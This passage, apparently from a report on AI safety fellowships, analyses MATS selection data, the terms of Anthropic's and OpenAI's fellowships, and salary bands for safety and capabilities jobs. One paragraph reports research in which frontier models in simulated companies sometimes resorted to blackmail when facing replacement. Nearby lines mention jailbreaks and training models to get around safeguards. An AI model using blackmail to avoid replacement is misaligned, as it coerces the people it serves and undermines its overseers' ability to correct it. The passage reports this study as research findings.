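The gap arises because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants the mentors would see. Under that arrangement, even random scores would produce a high AUC. Suppose MATS gave 1,000 applicants random scores and sent the 400 with the highest scores to mentors, who picked 100 of them by lottery. Of the 900 unsuccessful applicants, 600 would have scores below every successful applicant's. The other 300 would score the same on average as the successful applicants, so a successful applicant would outscore each of them half the time. The AUC would be (600 + 150)/900, or 0.83.

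The real cut was less strict than in the example, since MATS let some people with low composites through. But the example shows why 0.82 is poor evidence that the composite works. MATS considers 0.68 a less misleading figure, and the equivalent in the lottery example would be 0.5, so the composite carries some information about whom mentors want.

The composite score matches some mentors' rankings better than others'. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of about 0.20 between the composite and a stream's own ranking, with negative correlations in some streams. Mentors who study the internal workings of models put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those who study how to oversee and control AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills, so the same person could be an excellent candidate for one stream and a poor candidate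 for another.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, runs a separate selection process. In winter 2023–24 he gave 30 people a month of remote training that ended in a research sprint, and kept ten. In summer 2026, 14 of his trainees had failed MATS's central scoring stage, but eight of them still ended up on a ranking, mostly through his process. The sample is small, but it suggests that the composite rejected some applicants whom an experienced mentor would have wanted after seeing them work.

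All of these results are about how well the composite agreed with mentors' choices. When MATS wrote its analysis, the summer 2026 fellows had only just started, so nobody could yet compare their composites with their research.

### The CodeSignal coding test

MATS could make that comparison for an older measure, the programming tests from the company CodeSignal that it began using in winter 2023–24. It could then afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. According to Rocket and colleagues, 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Some applicants with perfect scores were still rejected.

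MATS later checked whether the test predicted two things: who got in, and how highly mentors rated the fellows during the programme.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The correlation compares the order of fellows on the test with their order in the ratings. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. With 60 or 70 people, chance can easily move it by 0.2 in either direction. Averaged over the three cohorts, it is about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so a strong positive relationship between test scores and ratings among fellows is very unlikely.

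The test predicted admission partly because MATS used it to decide admission. It is more surprising that the test did not predict ratings, since many fellows spend much of their time programming. MATS called the finding robust after three cohorts and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. For winter 2027, MATS still gave empirical-track applicants assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding assessment.

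### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined CodeSignal coding test scores with education and experience to predict mentors' ratings. For the summer 2025 and winter 2026 cohorts, it also included human reviewers' scores. These features explained 8% of the variation in ratings for winter 2024–25, 34% for summer 2025 and 26% for winter 2026.

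The summary of the analysis gives the figure as "at most ~25%", but two of the three results are higher. The published percentages probably overstate the application's predictive power, because MATS fitted and tested the formula on the same fellows. In the later cohorts, the formula used up to nine features for only 67 and 55 people. Nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation in groups that small, so the 8% could easily be chance.

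Human reviewers' scores predicted ratings better than a simple automated alternative did. According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from human reviewers explained 16% of the variation in ratings for summer 2025 and 18% for winter 2026. Counts of skills that a language model extracted from the same people's CVs explained 5% and 6%, hardly more than random numbers would. The full scoring system that MATS used in summer 2026 is richer than those counts and may predict better, but MATS had not run it on the older applications.

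The ratings are an imperfect measure. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation across the four. A mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. The mentors had also chosen these fellows and might not have wanted to admit a mistake. Separate graders marked fellows' research plans, and in winter 2026 their marks barely correlated with the mentors' ratings (0.06).

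MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found little change in the average rating as the programme grew more popular. If greater selectivity produced better fellows, the average might have risen.

| Cohort | Mean rating out of 10 | Share of fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 7.52 | 40% |

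Summer 2025 had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest average rating of the last three cohorts in this table. The differences are small, and winter 2026 may have been slightly better than the rest. Mentors probably judge fellows against what they have come to expect, and the mentors themselves change, so a flat average could hide improvement or decline. People in the field disagree sharply about which has happened.

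Publications are a less subjective outcome. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that application features predicted which fellows in four cohorts would later publish, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. In the two cohorts with reviewers' scores, the best single predictor was the score for the applicant's existing publication record. These figures, too, come from the small groups MATS used to fit the formula. They suggest that people who have published tend to publish again, and an employer could see an applicant's past publications on a CV without MATS's scores.

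### Why a useful test can look useless

All the comparisons between applications and ratings are limited because mentors rate only the people who got in. If a test helped decide who got in, its relationship with performance will look weaker among fellows than it would among all applicants, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose 400 people apply. Half are strong programmers, half have good research ideas, and the two strengths are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. Strong programming adds one point to the rating a person would get as a fellow, and good ideas add two. The programme admits everyone with at least one strength.

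| Applicants | Number | Rating as a fellow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong programming, strong ideas | 100 | 8 | Admitted |
| Strong programming, weak ideas | 100 | 6 | Admitted |
| Weak programming, strong ideas | 100 | 7 | Admitted |
| Weak programming, weak ideas | 100 | 5 | Rejected |

Among all 400 applicants, strong programmers would average 7 and weak programmers 6, a correlation of 0.45. Among the 300 fellows, both groups average 7 because the weak programmers who got in all have good ideas, so the correlation is zero. A programming test would still predict admission with an AUC of 0.83. The example shows the same pattern that MATS found with CodeSignal, even though programming skill does make people better fellows in the example.

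A correlation also shrinks when there is simply less variation left to measure. If a test has a correlation of r with performance among all applicants, and a programme selects on that test alone, the correlation among those admitted is approximately

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the programme takes the top tenth and scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to about 0.23, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a group of 60.

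Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour engineering test for MATS's megastream in summer 2026, and 87 applicants completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between their composite scores and their test results, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed the earlier stages, so their composite scores were close together. MATS warned that the relationship would probably be stronger among all applicants.

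The same caution applies to CodeSignal, which could be useful for turning away very weak programmers even though it doesn't help to rank fellows. MATS could find out by admitting a few people regardless of their test scores and seeing how they did. But this would take up mentors' limited time, and Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one.

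### What admission shows about ability

Range restriction matters less to an employer choosing between two former fellows than to MATS choosing among applicants, because the employer sees only people who got in. Within that group, CodeSignal scores barely predict how mentors rated fellows' work.

Admission is more informative when an employer compares a fellow with an unknown applicant. Only 0.9% of people in the bottom fifth on the composite ended up on a stream's ranking, compared with 28.7% in the top fifth, so a fellow is likely to have better technical skills and more relevant experience than the average applicant. At least one mentor has also looked at the application and wanted the person. An employer could learn much of this from a CV and a work sample, but one with hundreds of applications may prefer to rely on MATS's screening.

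Admission is much weaker evidence that a fellow is better than someone who just missed. In summer 2026, 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on the waiting list, and twice as many received offers. Rocket and colleagues had described the applicants who narrowly missed a place in an earlier cohort as generally quite talented, and MATS concluded that fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants were largely guesswork. An employer who hired only fellows would pass over many people who were about as good.

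Nobody has compared the research of MATS fellows and rejected applicants working under similar conditions, so the size of the difference in their ability is unknown. The best evidence MATS produces about an individual comes after admission, from a mentor who has watched the fellow work for three months and can describe what they did.

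## Fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Most mentors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellowships work for the company running the program, so fellows spend several months with people who may later help decide whether to hire them. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI's first cohort was due to start in September 2026.

### Anthropic's terms since 2025

Anthropic launched its programme in December 2024 as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research. In the previous year its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and Anthropic believed it could make faster progress on safety by helping more people with strong technical skills complete a first project. The pilot was mainly intended for people in mid-career technical roles who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it.

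The pilot paid each fellow $2,100 a week and provided about $10,000 a month for computing, human data and other research costs, according to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*. Fellows were not Anthropic employees. They worked from shared offices in Berkeley or London and used only open-source models and public APIs. Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish with a safety paper as first or joint first author.

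Since then Anthropic has shortened the fellowship and raised the pay twice.

| Start | Length | Weekly stipend | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Six months | $2,100 | $109,200 |
| October 2025 | Two months, with a possible four more | $2,100 | $109,200 |
| May, July and autumn 2026 | Four months, with a possible extension | $3,850 | $200,200 |
| January 2027 (economics and policy) | Four months, with a possible extension | $4,615 | $239,980 |

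Anthropic advertised the 2025 stipend as an annual salary of $109,200, though a fellow would have earned about $55,000 in six months. A 2026 fellow earned about $65,000 in four months. The January 2027 figure comes from a job board's copy of an Anthropic advertisement for economics and policy fellows. Until then, Anthropic had paid all kinds of fellows on this programme the same, so safety fellows will probably get the new rate too. In Britain the rise was much larger, from £2,310 a week to £3,440.

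The 2026 terms also included about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, nearly as much as the stipend. Anthropic therefore spent roughly $125,000 on each fellow in four months, not counting benefits or the mentors' time. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $218,000 on its average PhD fellow over five years.

### How Anthropic chooses its fellows

Anthropic gave its most detailed account of the selection process in August 2025, when applicants went through these stages:

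1. An application form, with the names of people who had worked with the applicant.
2. A 90-minute coding test in Python, while Anthropic collected written references.
3. A 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning.
4. A 15-minute discussion of research ideas with a team leader, and a five-hour take-home research project with a 30-minute review. Anthropic also called the references.

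The tests and interviews take about eight hours in total, two-thirds of which goes to the take-home project. The MATS applicant who described their experience spent 35 to 40 hours, but they were applying to nine streams. Anthropic thinks its coding test is unusually good, and for some teams as informative as an interview. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of test scores with fellows' later work, as MATS has.

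In mid-December, Anthropic chose which of the October 2025 fellows would have their fellowships extended by four months. Because those fellows had been selected twice, completing all six months was better evidence of ability than getting in.

Anthropic does not require fellows to have a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and says it cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials. If it selects fellows this way, employers could learn something from the fellowship that they would not learn from a CV. Most of Open Philanthropy's first PhD fellows already had impressive CVs, but a self-taught programmer who passes Anthropic's tests may have no other credential that a lab would recognise.

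Anthropic does not require fellows to have a PhD or earlier publications, but in its first announcement it counted a degree from a top university programme and competition prizes as evidence of technical excellence. It has published no breakdown of fellows' education, so the share without a PhD or earlier publications is unknown.

Anthropic does not seem to have published the number of applicants either, so outsiders cannot calculate the fellowship's acceptance rate. The programme has grown quickly, but applications have probably grown too. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school recommended the fellowship to students graduating that December (USC Viterbi, 2026). The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for graduate students, lists the terms under the heading "Award".

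Some of Anthropic's rules would make an acceptance rate hard to compare with MATS's. Applicants need permission to work full-time in the US, UK or Canada, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas. In August 2025 it also told applicants it had rejected since April that the programme was unlikely to suit them yet. That presumably put off many repeat applicants, who make up about a quarter of MATS applicants.

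### Papers and job offers

Anthropic has published some figures on what its fellows produce and where they go afterwards, but it has changed both the figures and the wording several times.

| Source of the figures | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Programme page for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
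| Advertisement for the same cohorts | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Advertisement from mid-2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Programme page for the January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of all fellows have published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined to work on safety |

The best-known figures, 80% and 40%, come from a very small group. Anthropic first gave them for the opening cohort. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, as planned, "over 40%" means at least five to seven people. Anthropic later used the same 40% for fellows who had received an offer. Both versions can be right only if nearly everyone who received an offer accepted it.

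The newer figures are the better guide because they cover many more people. The drop from 80% to 65% doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse, since they have had less time to publish their papers. The range of 25% to 50% for job offers suggests that a fellow's chances varied a good deal between cohorts.

Some of the papers attracted wide attention. In one project, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Other fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, the programs that control money on a blockchain. An earlier fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts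 that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic used the work in its own safeguards.

Mentors pitch the initial ideas for these projects, and fellows choose among them and shape them. A good paper is therefore stronger evidence of a fellow's ability to carry out research than of their ability to come up with research ideas. An employer who needs someone to lead a new research agenda would need other evidence.

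A job offer is a more serious judgement than a mentor's rating out of ten, because Anthropic bears the consequences of a bad hire. Anthropic told applicants that working with outsiders had given its teams substantial evidence about whom to hire. One of its safety researchers said in August 2025 that the fellowship and MATS were probably the company's main sources of recruits for safety jobs. The fellowship is in effect a long work trial, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of fellows with similar people who did not take part.

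Anthropic's hiring also affects what other employers can infer about the fellows it does not hire. If half of 100 fellows are excellent, and Anthropic hires 35 people of whom 30 are excellent, only 20 of the remaining 65 are excellent. The chance that a former fellow looking for work is excellent then falls from 50% to 31%. The real drop is probably smaller, because some fellows turn Anthropic down or finish when it has no suitable vacancy. The problem is smaller for MATS, whose fellows mostly go on to work for other organisations whatever their ability.

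### From safety alone to five workstreams

Anthropic originally offered only safety research, including work on security and on the possible welfare of AI systems. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic advertised AI security separately, but still as part of the same effort. In the middle of the year it opened the programme to other teams, and Anthropic listed five workstreams:

- AI safety
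- AI security
- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning
- economics and societal impacts

By September 2026 Anthropic had renamed the economics group the Anthropic Institute Fellows.

Some of the new work is capabilities research. Reinforcement learning fellows may build environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model practises on, to improve Claude in their own areas of expertise. Others may improve training data or develop new learning algorithms. The workstream also includes environments for safety tasks, so not all of its fellows work on capabilities.

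Anthropic was open about the change, referring to "capabilities-focused projects" in the reinforcement learning advertisement and explaining that it supports fellows on those projects directly. Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, supports the safety and security fellows and also handles the applications. Everyone applied through the same form, which asked for their preferences, and Anthropic considered each candidate for all five workstreams by default. It planned to separate the safety and capabilities applications in later rounds.

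Anthropic also changed its description of a suitable candidate. For the cohorts starting in May and July, it wanted people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who hoped to move into safety research. A few months later, it asked for people motivated by making AI safe and beneficial for society who hoped to move into AI research. Almost anyone applying to an AI company could sincerely claim the newer motive, so Anthropic learns much less from it about what an applicant cares about.

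The boundary had been unclear even when the programme was officially about safety. In August 2025 a critic on a forum for AI safety researchers argued that two of the fellows' latest papers were not mainly about safety. One showed that models sometimes give worse answers when they reason for longer. The other presented a way to train models without human labels, which its abstract described as useful for improving frontier models. The critic advised applicants to make sure they would not end up on such a project.

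A defender replied that perhaps one project in six had ended up outside safety, and another one in six served both safety and capabilities. They thought this was a good ratio because research often departs from its original plan. This is a reasonable defence of safety projects that changed direction, but it doesn't apply to the reinforcement learning workstream, where some fellows set out to improve capabilities from the start.

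Anthropic has also created fellowships outside this programme. In summer 2026 it brought in more than 20 STEM Fellows with science or engineering expertise to work on what it called "capability gaps" in Claude. They worked in its San Francisco office with internal evaluation tools and earned about $3,800 a week. Safety fellows mainly used tools available outside the company, so the STEM Fellows had closer access to the company than most newcomers to safety research did.

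In October 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a second round of STEM Fellows and a new scheme for Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, who work on Claude's reasoning in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, the data and tests from the first STEM Fellows now inform Claude's training. Fellows in the new round will earn $100,000 to $167,000 for four months.

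UK Fundraising's *Anthropic launches $150mn Claude Corps fellowship to place AI-trained workers* (2026) describes a much larger scheme, which will put 1,000 early-career people into American nonprofits for a year. The fellows will help charities use AI, and they need no particular education. A partner organisation, CodePath, employs and trains them.

| Anthropic fellowship | Main work | Pay as an annual rate |
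|---|---|---|
| Safety and security workstreams, 2026 | Finding and reducing dangers from AI | $200,200 |
| Reinforcement learning and systems workstreams, 2026 | Largely making models more capable or efficient | $200,200 |
| Economics workstream, 2026 | Effects of AI on society | $200,200 |
| STEM and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows, 2027 | Testing and improving Claude's reasoning in expert fields | $300,000–$500,000 |
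| Claude Corps, from October 2026 | Helping nonprofits use AI | $85,000 |

In 2026, Anthropic's original programme offered capabilities fellows, who worked on machine learning systems, the same $3,850 a week as safety fellows. Applicants therefore gave up no pay by choosing safety work.

The STEM and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows will earn considerably more than that, but they are more experienced. STEM applicants need a PhD and several years of further work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Conceptual Reasoning Fellows may still be finishing a PhD, and an economist at that stage would earn at least 25% more than a fellow in economics and policy starting the same month. Anthropic may be paying for the extra education, so the gap is not clear evidence that it values capabilities work more.

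### What "Anthropic Fellow" says about a person's field

In 2025 an employer could assume that an Anthropic fellow had worked on safety, though a few projects were disputed. By 2027 employers will not be able to tell from the title alone whether a fellow studied deception in language models, made training runs faster or wrote philosophy problems for Claude. Anthropic has not published how many fellows work in each area.

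A specialist employer can easily find out what a fellow worked on, mostly from the name of the workstream and otherwise from the fellow's paper and mentor. None of the seven people Anthropic named as possible mentors for reinforcement learning was among the 15 it had named for the May and July safety cohorts. A safety team hiring a former fellow would recognise the safety mentors but probably not the reinforcement learning ones.

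People outside the field are more likely to notice the company's name than the workstream. In May 2026, Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported the expansion but still called the programme an AI safety fellowship in its headline. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) presented the programme as a chance to enter the AI industry without publications or prestigious internships. A reader attracted by that description might be equally happy in any of the five workstreams.

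The change could mean that the fellowship draws fewer people into safety research. Before mid-2026, an ambitious programmer who used the fellowship to get Anthropic's name on their CV had to spend several months on safety research, and some who came for the name may have become interested in the work. Now the same person can get the name, the pay and a possible job by working on capabilities.

But it could also leave the safety workstream with more committed applicants. When safety was the only option, people who preferred capabilities research had a reason to exaggerate their concern about risk. They have less reason now that other workstreams offer the same pay and the same employer's name, so choosing safety is better evidence that an applicant cares about risk. This depends on Anthropic following applicants' preferences when it assigns places. If applicants expect safety to be easier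 to get into, some will still choose it for that reason.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for external researchers, engineers and other practitioners on 6 April 2026. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priorities for work on existing and future systems include testing models for dangers, overseeing AI agents, protecting privacy and preventing serious misuse. Each fellow must produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models).

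OpenAI's fellowship pays the same as Anthropic's did in 2026. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. Over 21 weeks the stipend comes to about $81,000, more than the $75,000 that OpenAI's earlier Superalignment fellowship paid a graduate student for a year. Applicants had until 3 May to apply, and those who passed the first stage took technical tests and had interviews with mentors. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July.

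OpenAI gives fellows mentors and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems. They can therefore study the models OpenAI sells, but cannot inspect an unreleased model or see how the company trained it. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, alongside people on other fellowships. Constellation handles applications for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellowships.

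OpenAI posted the announcement on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by the journalist Ronan Farrow, The Next Web reported. Farrow wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team and its AGI-readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI. OpenAI had also dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its US tax filings.

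On a critical reading, OpenAI was using a fairly cheap programme for outsiders to distract from the loss of permanent safety teams. Each fellow costs OpenAI about $150,000 in stipend and computing, so even a cohort of 30 would cost less than $5 million. OpenAI said the programme was meant to support independent safety and alignment research and develop the next generation of talent.

The timing is weak evidence for the critical reading. OpenAI had already settled the dates, the workspace and the application process, which must have taken longer than a few hours. It could still have chosen the day with the article in mind, since magazines usually contact a company before publishing an investigation of it.

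The terms of the fellowship are a stronger basis for criticism. Fellows without internal access can't examine models before release or object to a launch, as permanent staff can, and they leave after five months. The fellowship can't replace the teams that OpenAI dissolved, but OpenAI did not present it as a replacement, and outside researchers may be freer than staff to publish unwelcome results.

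OpenAI does not seem to have published the names or number of fellows in the first cohort, or how many people applied. The fellows' research is not due until February 2027, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

### What gives the lab fellowships their prestige

OpenAI's fellowship had a high reputation before anyone had completed it. In the forum discussion *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, one participant made a grid of programmes by how prepared applicants should be, and put both lab fellowships in the most competitive group, along with MATS. The participant had used Claude to find the programmes and admitted that the placements were based partly on impression. OpenAI's programme had no former fellows and no published acceptance rate, so that impression must have come largely from OpenAI's name, the fellowship's terms and the people likely to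 apply.

Anthropic can also attract applicants with its mentors. Its 2026 list included Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever; Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher; and Collin Burns, the former Open Philanthropy fellow. A reference from one of them would help a fellow with most employers in the field, whatever those employers thought of the programme. OpenAI named no mentors in its announcement, so applicants had to rely more on the company's reputation.

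The labs also pay far more than nonprofit fellowships, including the Astra Fellowship run by Constellation.

| Fellowship | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | About $16,700 | About $15,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About $16,700 | Up to $15,000 |
| Astra | $8,400 | About $15,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $6,400, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 in technical streams |

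The computing budgets are almost the same, so the labs' extra money goes to the fellows personally rather than to larger experiments. The higher pay matters most to people who already have good salaries. An engineer earning $250,000 a year would have given up about $70,000 to join Anthropic's first cohort for six months. In 2026 the same engineer would have given up about $16,000 over four months, and at the January 2027 rate about $3,000.

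Higher pay makes the programme accessible to the experienced engineers Anthropic wanted from the beginning, but it also makes joining much weaker evidence of commitment. Engineers still take a risk when they leave a permanent job for a temporary place, and their willingness to take it may now be a better test of motive than the pay.

Prestige can attract people to work that they doubt would be useful. One person considering Anthropic's fellowship in 2025 noticed a strong urge to do work that others would respect, but leaned against applying because they feared that their research ideas would do more for capabilities than for safety. One comment can't show how common either feeling is.

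The chance of a job is probably the biggest advantage of Anthropic's fellowship over OpenAI's. Anthropic tells applicants that more than a third of past fellows have joined the company, and it has asked for people interested in a full-time role. OpenAI's announcement mentioned no route to a job. OpenAI may still hire some of its fellows, but applicants had no record to judge their chances by.

Google DeepMind's researchers supervise newcomers through MATS, which named them among its mentors for autumn 2026, along with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. A MATS fellow can therefore work with a frontier lab's staff without holding a fellowship in the lab's name. MATS offered $5,000 a month that autumn, plus housing, meals and travel, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fellows were getting more than three times as much in cash.

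## Advertised pay for safety and capabilities researchers

In 2026, Anthropic paid its safety and capabilities fellows the same weekly stipend, but that spring it advertised permanent jobs in alignment research at $350,000 to $500,000 a year and in reinforcement learning research at $500,000 to $850,000. OpenAI advertised most of its safety and capabilities research jobs at the same salary range, $295,000 to $445,000.

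Since 2023, California has required most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, so anyone can compare the salaries they advertise for different kinds of research.

### How to compare the advertisements

The fairest comparison is between a safety job and a capabilities job advertised by the same lab, in the same city, at about the same time. Labs split pay between salary and shares differently, so comparing one lab's safety jobs with another's capabilities jobs could mislead. Pay bands can also change quickly. Anthropic, for example, changed the band for its alignment job at least three times between April 2024 and March 2026.

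Job boards often keep old figures. In June 2026, GrabJobs was still showing an early 2025 pay band of $280,000 to $690,000 for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Fast AI Jobs put "$350,000 – $350,000" at the top of its copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), although the text underneath gave the correct range of $350,000 to $500,000. The labs' own pages are more reliable where available.

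The midpoint of a band is halfway between its lowest and highest salary. Dividing one midpoint by the other gives a simple measure of the gap:

ratio = midpoint of the safety band / midpoint of the capabilities band

A ratio of 1 means the midpoints match, and a lower ratio means the safety job has the lower midpoint. The midpoint can differ from the average salary of the people hired, because a lab might hire mostly near the bottom of one band and near the top of another.

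### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic posted its alignment job and its main reinforcement learning job on the same day, 6 March 2026, and both were in San Francisco. The salary was $350,000 to $500,000 for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and $500,000 to $850,000 for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026). Anthropic had the same alignment band on its own job board on 12 March, and the reinforcement learning band was there in April. The midpoints are $425,000 and $675,000, so

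ratio = 425,000 / 675,000 = 0.63.

The alignment midpoint is about 63% of the reinforcement learning midpoint, a difference of $250,000 a year.

The two bands meet only at $500,000, so the gap doesn't depend on using midpoints. If Anthropic keeps to its bands, its highest-paid new alignment researcher earns no more than its lowest-paid new reinforcement learning researcher.

Some people could probably do either the alignment or the reinforcement learning job at Anthropic. Alignment researchers there test the company's safety techniques by training models to get around them, and they also run reinforcement learning experiments. Anthropic considers experience with reinforcement learning an advantage for the alignment job. The main difference is that it looks for reinforcement learning candidates with industry experience in machine learning research, and alignment candidates with some familiarity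 with safety research.

Around late May, Anthropic advertised a wider band, $350,000 to $850,000, for its *Research Engineer, Pretraining* job. The alignment band starts at the same salary, but its midpoint is 71% of the pretraining midpoint. A junior researcher might therefore lose nothing by choosing alignment, while a very senior one could lose up to $350,000 a year. In March, Anthropic used the same band for a reinforcement learning job about making code run fast on AI chips, so not every reinforcement learning job started at $500,000.

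The other safety jobs were close to the alignment band. Anthropic's *Research Scientist / Engineer, Honesty* (2026), a job reducing false statements by models, had the same salary band. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* ran from $315,000 to $560,000. Most of the higher bands were for jobs training models, but Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist Reward Models*, a job on the models that score another model's answers during training, was also at $350,000 to $500,000.

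The gap lasted into the summer. Anthropic advertised the alignment job again on 30 June with the same pay range. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), a job training models to write software, appeared on 11 June with a range of $500,000 to $850,000, which was unchanged after an update on 21 August.

| Anthropic job, 2026 | Advertised | Salary band | Midpoint | Alignment midpoint as a share |
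|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Science | March | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | |
| Honesty | March | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | 100% |
| Interpretability | April | $315,000–$560,000 | $437,500 | 97% |
| Reward models (senior) | June | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 | 100% |
| Performance reinforcement learning | March | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | 71% |
| Pretraining | May | $350,000–$850,000 | $600,000 | 71% |
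| Reinforcement learning | March | $500,000–$850,000 | $675,000 | 63% |
| Code reinforcement learning | June | $500,000–$850,000 | $675,000 | 63% |

### When Anthropic's gap appeared

Two years earlier, Anthropic advertised higher maximum salaries for alignment than for pretraining. In April 2024 it listed *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* at $280,000 to $600,000, while it advertised pretraining that year at $315,000 to $510,000. In March 2025 the difference was larger, with Anthropic offering up to $690,000 for alignment and no more than $340,000 for pretraining.

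| Date | Alignment | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 | $315,000–$510,000 | |
| March 2025 | $280,000–$690,000 | $315,000–$340,000 | |
| Early January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 | $340,000–$425,000 | $280,000–$425,000 (one new team: $500,000–$850,000) |
| March to June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | $500,000–$850,000 (one job from $350,000) |

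The alignment midpoint was 107% of the pretraining midpoint in 2024 and 148% in March 2025. It then fell to 86% in January 2026 and 71% in the spring.

Anthropic probably did not pay alignment researchers 50% more than pretraining researchers in 2025. The alignment band that March was $410,000 wide, enough to cover anyone from a fairly new researcher to a very senior one, whereas the pretraining band was $25,000 wide and may have covered a single level of seniority. By August 2025, Anthropic was advertising alignment at $315,000 to $340,000 as well. The company had probably changed how it wrote its bands rather than halved its top alignment salary in five months, so the earlier figures are probably weak evidence of which group earned more.

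The bands for January 2026 are easier to compare. Anthropic still advertised alignment jobs at $315,000 to $340,000, while its main reinforcement learning job, then called *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Horizons)*, was at $280,000 to $425,000. The alignment midpoint was 93% of the reinforcement learning midpoint. *Research Engineer, Pre-training* was at $340,000 to $425,000, so the top of the alignment band was the bottom of the pretraining band.

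The much larger gap with reinforcement learning appeared in the advertisements between January and 6 March, but Anthropic may have raised reinforcement learning salaries earlier and been slow to update the Horizons advertisement. Its *Research Engineer, Universes*, a job building realistic environments in which models practise long tasks, already offered $500,000 to $850,000 on 10 January. The Horizons advertisement was out of date by then. It listed the team's work on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which the spring version replaced with the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

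In the same revision, the midpoint salary for alignment rose by 30% between January and March, while the reinforcement learning midpoint rose by 91%. The pretraining midpoint rose by 57% between January and May. Someone who joined the alignment team in the spring could therefore expect to earn considerably more than a recruit the year before and still be much further behind colleagues in reinforcement learning.

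In January, Anthropic described most of these figures as "expected base compensation". By the spring it called them an "annual compensation range", though both versions had the heading "Annual Salary". If the new figures include something besides base salary, part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of pay. The wording changed for both alignment and reinforcement learning roles, so it can't explain the gap between them.

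### OpenAI in 2026

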